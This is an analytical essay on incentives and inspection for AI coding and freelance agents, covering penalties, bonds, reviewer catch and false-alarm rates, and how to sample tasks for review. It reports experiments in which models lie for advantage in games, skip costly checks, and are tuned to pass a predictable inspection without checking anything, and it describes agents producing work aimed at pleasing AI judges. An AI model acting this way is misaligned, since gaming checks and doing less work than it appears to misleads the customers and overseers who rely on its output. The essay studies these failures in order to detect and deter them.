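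Penalties can also reduce dishonesty in a game. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), two copies of a model divided 100 units of a resource in proportion to the value each reported placing on them, so overstating that value earned a larger share. In some rounds, a copy that misstated its value lost 80 or 250 units from its score, and the larger penalty exceeded anything it could gain by lying. Across six models, the size of the penalty affected lying more than twice as strongly as instructions about honesty (0.250 against 0.112 on a standardised scale).

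In another of their games, six agents contributed to a common pool, and the incentive was a verbal restatement instead of a binding penalty. That incentive had about a third of the effect of the instructions (0.054 against 0.168). The two games measure different behavior, so the binding penalty may not have caused the difference. Both games also measure manipulation rather than low effort. The binding penalty only lowered a score within the game, and one model, from Meta's Llama family, hardly responded to it.

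These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. In the puzzles and writing contests, the task already defined the goal as a correct answer or the best entry, and a promised reward did not change what counted as good work. In the games, the points defined the goal, so changing them changed which choice was right. If this explanation is correct, a penalty changes a model's behavior only if it redefines the task, not if it just raises the stakes. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and older models' response to threatened losses doesn't fit it well.

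### From choices in a game to effort at work

A coding agent faces choices like the one in Malenfant's game. After editing the rounding function, it can run the full test suite or declare the job finished. If its instructions set a penalty for every test run, some models would probably run fewer tests. A reseller could reduce effort this way without changing the model or the token budget, and a customer who asks an agent to keep costs down might accidentally do the same.

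The games don't justify a broader conclusion than that, because Fable 5's behavior in one variant was a poor guide to its behavior in another variant of the same game. When Malenfant scripted the partner's behavior, Fable almost always paid for the check. When models had to play the whole game themselves, including warning the partner and acting on warnings, Fable chose the check in 56% of cases when it was free, 6% when it cost 0.15, and none when it cost 0.40.

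A model's choice of task also doesn't always predict how well it does the task. Nahum and colleagues found that models were more likely to pick a task when promised a reward for it, but the reward didn't reliably improve their work. Zhou and Ackerman found the same mismatch between what models chose and how well they wrote. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how manipulative they were in each of five settings, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated (an average correlation of 0.055). For example, the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

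A game also presents the model with the decision that matters. Malenfant's models were told the cost of the check, their share of the prize and the available actions, and they made a single choice. An agent fixing the invoicing software takes dozens of steps, and its instructions may not indicate that the year-end tax rule needs checking. A model could follow the payoffs perfectly in the game and still miss the check at work, because nobody presented it as a choice. The same doubt applies to contract games such as those in *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025), which place language models in a contracting problem with hidden effort.

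### Who should post the bond

Based on the evidence, a customer has little reason to require a stake from an AI agent. Some proposals have the agent put up a stake from its own account, but the money belongs to whoever funds that account, so if the stake deters anyone, it deters the owner. A customer can easily tell the agent about the stake, but shouldn't count on this to improve the work.

The bond should come from the party that sets the agent's effort and keeps the savings from reducing it. This is usually the reseller when tests are skipped or token budgets are small, and it is the provider when a model is substituted or the default effort is lowered. If the firm runs the agent itself and chooses its budget, a bond from anyone else can cover only the part of the work the firm doesn't control.

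A bond on the reseller can improve the work even if the model never responds to money, because it can lead the reseller to buy a better setup. Suppose the reseller's cheap setup costs 50 cents per patch and produces a sound one 60% of the time, while a better setup costs $2.40, or 4.8 times as much, and always succeeds. These proportions come from Su's experiment, where the 4.8 was an average over easy and hard tasks. With the same inspections as before and only the $8 fee at stake, the reseller stays with the cheap setup even if the firm inspects every patch. With the $30 bond added, the better setup pays for itself once the firm inspects a quarter of them.

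This argument still assumes that the reseller responds to profit, which is a much safer assumption about a company than about a model. When Sreenivas and Larson tested simple learning algorithms in the role of the reseller, the algorithms settled near the most profitable response to a contract. But none of these experiments charged a real firm for bad work by its agents. A reseller might not know which settings would improve the work, or might find it cheaper to dispute claims.

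An agent might also find a way to pass the inspection without doing the work. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions so that the models would score higher in the full game. With the new instructions, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 raised its team's success from 22% to 100%, but it paid for the check in only 0.3% of cases, down from 51%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, in which the unsafe option always looked most valuable. Removing the pattern reduced success to 12.5%, and reversing it reduced success to zero.

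A bonded reseller that tunes its agent to a predictable inspection could similarly end up with an agent that passes but no longer checks anything. A different method, crediting a check only when it improved the result, led Muse to make the check every time, and the team kept succeeding after the pattern changed. The reseller has a reason to use this second method only if the firm's inspections vary enough to catch an agent tuned with the first.

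### An experiment that could settle it

A useful experiment would give a coding agent real bug fixes, leave its reasoning budget free to vary and judge the patches with tests chosen after delivery. It would also record the reasoning tokens, the files read and the tests run, because an agent might work harder without succeeding more often. The researchers could divide the jobs among five groups:

1. The agent gets ordinary instructions, and nobody pays a penalty.
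2. The instructions say that a bad patch will cost the reseller $38, but nobody collects it.
3. The instructions tell the agent to read every affected file and run every test.
4. After a bad patch, the agent has a smaller token budget for its next jobs, and its instructions say so.
5. The reseller really does lose $38 for a bad patch and may change any setting it likes, but the agent's instructions don't mention the money.

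Comparing the second group with the first would show whether a stated penalty affects real work. The third group would show whether the measurements can detect extra effort, as the direct appeal did for Zhou and Ackerman. The fourth would test a penalty that changes what the agent can do, which Su proposed but tried only in simulation. Such a penalty might well backfire, since an agent with fewer tokens has less chance of fixing the next bug.

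Detecting a rise in success from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 fixes in each group, by the formula used earlier for test runs. At $8 a fix, that would cost $10,000 per group. Giving every group the same bugs would reduce the number needed. The fifth group is harder to arrange, because a reseller that knew which jobs carried a bond could move effort to them from its other work. The researchers would have to assign the bond to whole resellers, or to whole months of a reseller's work, and they would need dozens of such resellers or months to separate the effect from ordinary differences between companies.

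If bonded resellers bought more computation and delivered more working patches, while the stated penalty changed nothing, bonds would be worthwhile and customers could stop writing threats into prompts. If the resellers' settings stayed the same, the sceptics would be right about firms as well as models, and the money would be better spent on inspections.

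## How much poor work do reviewers catch, and at what cost?

An inspection is worthwhile only if the inspector can tell bad work from good. In the earlier examples, the invoicing firm's engineer caught 60% of bad patches and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones. Real reviewers have done much better and much worse.

### Errors in drafts that doctors reviewed

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors already review AI-drafted text. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of these, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* They submitted 35–45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and 75% of the physicians considered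 the drafts safe, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

Reviewers of transcribed medical notes have done far better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because someone correcting a transcript can check it against what the doctor said, while someone checking a reply to a patient has to work out what a good reply would contain. Reviewing a patch to invoicing software is more like checking the reply.

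*For the record* also notes that omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. This makes low effort harder to detect, since it mostly results in omissions.

### Automation bias in reading mammograms

A reviewer may also miss an error they would have noticed without the machine's suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues measured this automation bias by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results.

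| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is with correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may exist because good suggestions helped the radiologists. The suggestions were also simulated, and a real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Even so, the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong.

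Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could change their answer. They changed it to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make changes from correct to wrong more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used an identification task and found that the rate of changes from correct to wrong was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

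In both studies, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same precaution for people who supervise agents.

Motivation may also affect how much reviewers catch. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. The radiologists are an exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a patch also takes more effort than approving it, since approval takes one click and rejection requires an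 explanation and another round of review.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free advice.

### Maintainers and tests on the same patches

False alarms are harder to measure, because someone has to establish that the rejected work was sound. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a rough figure. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project's code) to review 296 AI-written patches for bugs in three open-source projects. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the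 projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. If every rejection was a false alarm, the false alarm rate was 32%, about three times the rate assumed for the invoicing firm's engineer. That is probably too high, because standards may have changed since the projects first accepted these patches, and the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Still, the result shows that competent reviewers can often disagree about work that is nearly good enough.

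Even after METR adjusted for the 68% benchmark, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's style. For 27 bugs, maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those bugs.

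For the invoicing firm, a failed test is therefore strong evidence that a patch is bad, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that it is good. If the firm pays for every patch that passes the tests, it may pay for many that its own engineers would send back. It might still be content with some of them, since a clumsily written patch can calculate tax correctly.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better.

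### How people judge freelance projects

Most delegated work has no test suite. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work of a human professional. An evaluator compares the AI's version with the professional's and gives one of three ratings:

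1. A reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better overall than the professional's version.

Three people rate each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards. They didn't use AI judges, because evaluating a project can require learning new software and examining video, 3D models and other files at length.

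When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for that model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Even at 41.3%, a customer who gave one of these projects to Fable 5.2 would be more likely than not to receive unacceptable work, so someone would have to check it.

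Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because evaluators at that time rejected almost everything. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). If they each accepted 41.3% at random, they would agree only 52% of the time, so measuring agreement again now would be a much better test of the evaluators' judgment. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

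### AI reviewers and planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so a firm could catch many more errors by using several reviewers that miss different ones. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when reviewers are combined.

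All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while two open-weight models tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of all errors. Claude Code caught only 29% of the errors in astrophysics papers when it wrote free-form reviews, but was among the strongest systems when it wrote structured ones.

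An AI reviewer may also find a defect and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At high effort, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews described the defect. Perhaps the model treated the missing behavior as something the bug report didn't require. A firm that reads only the verdict would miss defects described in reviews it has already paid for. Most of the false alarms in this study were about behavior that the official fix also had.

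Human reviewers seem to have a clearer advantage at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human comments but only 5.4% of AI comments, while formatting accounted for 2.8% of human comments and 19.0% of AI comments. Three AI reviewers were given the same changes as the people and reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 human concerns. These two percentages aren't ordinary catch rates, because the scoring was strict and a concern that only a person raised isn't always a real defect. But they fit Litvak's result, and they suggest that an AI reviewer could easily comment on every line of a patch without noticing that the year-end tax rule is missing.

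### When there is no right answer to find

Even when work contains no definite error, the customer needs to know whether it is any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on proposals for AI safety research. Ten experienced researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence, and the one that researcher preferred counts as the correct answer.

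Other researchers' scores agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a judge that guesses could easily score anywhere between 40% and 60%, so the lowest scores suggest little ability at this task rather than reliably wrong judgments.

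Suppose a firm rejects whichever of two pieces of work its judge likes less. The AI judge, with 60% agreement, rejects the worse piece 60% of the time (its catch rate) and the better one 40% of the time (its false alarm rate), a difference of 20 percentage points. For the human researchers, the difference is 54 points. If rejection carries a $20 penalty, the expected penalty is therefore $4 higher for the worse piece than for the better one under the AI judge, and $10.80 higher under the human researchers. At 50% agreement, the two rates are equal, so the penalty no longer deters poor work.

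Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. They also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, so a firm that relies on an AI judge also needs to know what level of reasoning effort the judge uses.

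The human standard is uncertain, since researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time before the discussions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had used few tokens and had no web search. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time.

Agents may also learn to produce work that AI judges rate highly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at this, though the work might not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a reason to keep some human judgments that the agent can't predict.

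### The cost of work that only looks finished

When the person who delegated the work doesn't check it, the next person to use it has to. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI-generated content that looks like good work but does little to advance the task. According to a summary of their September 2025 survey of 1,150 US desk workers on the software blog Tech Trenches, 40% had received workslop in the previous month and estimated that each incident took nearly two hours to deal with. At $60 an hour, two hours of an engineer's time would cost $120, the same as twelve $10 reviews.

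BetterUp sells coaching to companies, so it benefits if employers see workslop as a serious problem. It also paid for the data in a follow-up study of 962 workers, about 53% of whom admitted passing on AI output that was poor, careless or of no help to the recipient.

The first survey relies on what people noticed and remembered. Recipients may have blamed AI for a colleague's own bad writing, or overestimated the time they lost because they were annoyed. They also couldn't report poor work they didn't recognise, which may be the most expensive kind. The 40% is a share of workers, not of documents, so it doesn't show what share of AI-assisted work is poor.

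### Does checking get cheaper too?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that checking will become the main limit on what firms can safely delegate. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. Agents can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check, and competition pushes firms to use that work unchecked.

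| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

If a patch costs $1 to generate and $10 to review, cutting the generation cost tenfold lowers the total only from $11 to $10.10. A firm will be tempted to skip the review and save $10 instead. Catalini and colleagues add that automating junior work removes the practice through which people become expert reviewers.

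There is some evidence that reviewers' time is already scarce. According to Tech Trenches, the analytics company LinearB looked at 8.1 million proposed code changes and found that a quarter of those written by agents waited more than 17.6 hours for a review to start, compared with 3.4 hours for changes made without AI. But LinearB sells tools for tracking such delays, and agents' changes may wait longer simply because teams give agents less urgent work.

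The argument is much weaker for tasks that are quick to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that AI spread first in uses where people could judge the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Work that takes a long time can also be quick to check. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge projects that had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours. Even three evaluations take about a fiftieth of the time the work took.

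But the index probably makes checking look easier than it usually is. Evaluators could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a customer would not have. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that was hard to evaluate on their platform, including back-end development, which would probably include invoicing software.

Even a short piece of work can be slow to check. Dartmouth researchers found that doctors can take longer to edit AI-drafted replies to patients than to write their own, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-Drafted Patient Portal Messages Increase Physician Editing Time*. The drafts often contained errors and unnecessary details, and failed to ask relevant follow-up questions.

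Automatic tests cost almost nothing to run, but METR's maintainers found many faults that the tests had missed. Catalini and colleagues' prediction therefore holds for the parts of a job that need a person's judgment, even when a program can check the rest. It is least convincing for jobs whose whole result is easy to verify, such as a currency exchange with a bank receipt.

AI reviewers might lower the cost of the remaining checks. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems miss some of the same errors. Litvak's experiment partly supports this warning. The systems' mistakes differed enough for a group to catch 22 more errors than the best system did alone, but none of them detected the seven missing pieces of information.

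### Which tasks are worth reviewing

Suppose the invoicing firm delegates 1,000 tasks and 50 of them are done deficiently. A review costs $10 per task and catches 70% of deficient tasks, and each one missed costs $300. Reviewing everything costs $10,000, catches 35 deficient tasks and avoids $10,500 in losses, a net gain of $500. If a quick first check, such as a program that reads the agent's logs, can pick out 200 risky tasks that include 30 of the deficient ones, reviewing only those costs $2,000 and avoids $6,300 in losses. The net gain is then $4,300, minus the cost of the first check.

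| Tasks reviewed | Cost of reviews | Defects caught | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $10,000 | 35 | $10,500 | $500 |
| A random 200 | $2,000 | 7 | $2,100 | $100 |
| The riskiest 200 | $2,000 | 21 | $6,300 | $4,300 |
| The other 800 | $8,000 | 14 | $4,200 | −$3,800 |

If c is the cost of a review, d the catch rate and L the loss from a missed defect, a review pays for itself when the share of deficient tasks is above

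c/(dL) = $10/(0.7 × $300) = 4.8%.

The share of deficient tasks is barely above this threshold in the full set, far above it in the riskiest fifth (15%), and well below it in the rest (2.5%). A random fifth has, on average, the same share of deficient tasks as the full set, so reviewing it brings a fifth of the costs and a fifth of the benefits.

These results depend heavily on the reviewer. At the physicians' catch rate of one third, a full review would cost $10,000 and avoid only $5,000 of losses, but reviewing the riskiest fifth would cost $2,000 and still avoid $3,000. False alarms also cost money. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound tasks and each mistake costs another $10 to sort out, a full review costs $950 more and no longer pays. At the 32% rate suggested by METR's maintainers, the extra cost would be $3,040 for a full review and about $540 for the riskiest fifth.

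The firm also has to decide how thorough each review should be. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts based on company financial statements and could look up one line of a statement at a time. It caught none of the planted errors without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The study counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours.

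On those figures, if 5% of drafts are deficient, nine lookups take 27 minutes and save an average of 30. A single lookup takes 3 minutes and saves 9.6, so the brief check has a larger net gain. If 10% are deficient, the thorough check is clearly better. The exact percentages are uncertain because each level had only 25 deficient drafts, but a quick look at many tasks can be worth more than a full review of each.

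### What random samples still add

A firm that reviews only its riskiest tasks doesn't learn how good the rest are. In the example, the reviewer finds 21 defects in the riskiest 200 tasks, and the 70% catch rate implies that there are about 30. If the other 800 tasks are all sound, 3% of the work is deficient overall. If they aren't, the share could be much higher, and the firm can't tell how much higher from these reviews.

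A firm can estimate the share of all tasks with defects by reviewing a random sample. If the reviewer finds confirmed defects in 7 of 200 randomly chosen tasks, or 3.5%, dividing by the reviewer's 70% catch rate gives an estimate of 5%. With so few defects, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4% to 10%, but the estimate doesn't depend on the firm's guess about which tasks are risky.

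The word "confirmed" matters here. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of sound tasks and nobody checks the rejections. The sample then produces about 26 rejections, or 13%. If r is the share rejected and f the false alarm rate, the estimated share of deficient tasks is

(r − f)/(d − f) = (0.13 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 5%.

This is again 5%, but the margin of error is now about 8 percentage points either way, so the rejected tasks are worth checking again. The formula divides by d − f, so if a reviewer rejects good and bad work equally often, the firm can't use the rejections to estimate how good a seller's work is. The firm can estimate d and f for its own reviewers by mixing in some tasks with planted errors and some it already knows to be sound, as METR did with accepted human patches.

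Random samples can also reveal faults that the first check wasn't designed to find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food assistance payments. When the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the total to 27.

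Finally, a seller that knows which tasks the firm considers safe can cut effort on those without risk. Suppose cutting effort saves the seller $3 per task and a rejection costs it $38. With a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a review increases the seller's expected loss from cutting effort by $22.80. To make cutting effort unprofitable, the firm has to review about 13% of the 800 apparently safe tasks at random, or about 105 tasks. These reviews cost $1,050 and avoid about $550 of losses by catching defects, so the firm spends a net $500 on deterrence. If the seller would otherwise let the share of deficient work among the 800 tasks rise from 2.5% to 5%, the random reviews prevent 20 more defects, which saves the firm $6,000.
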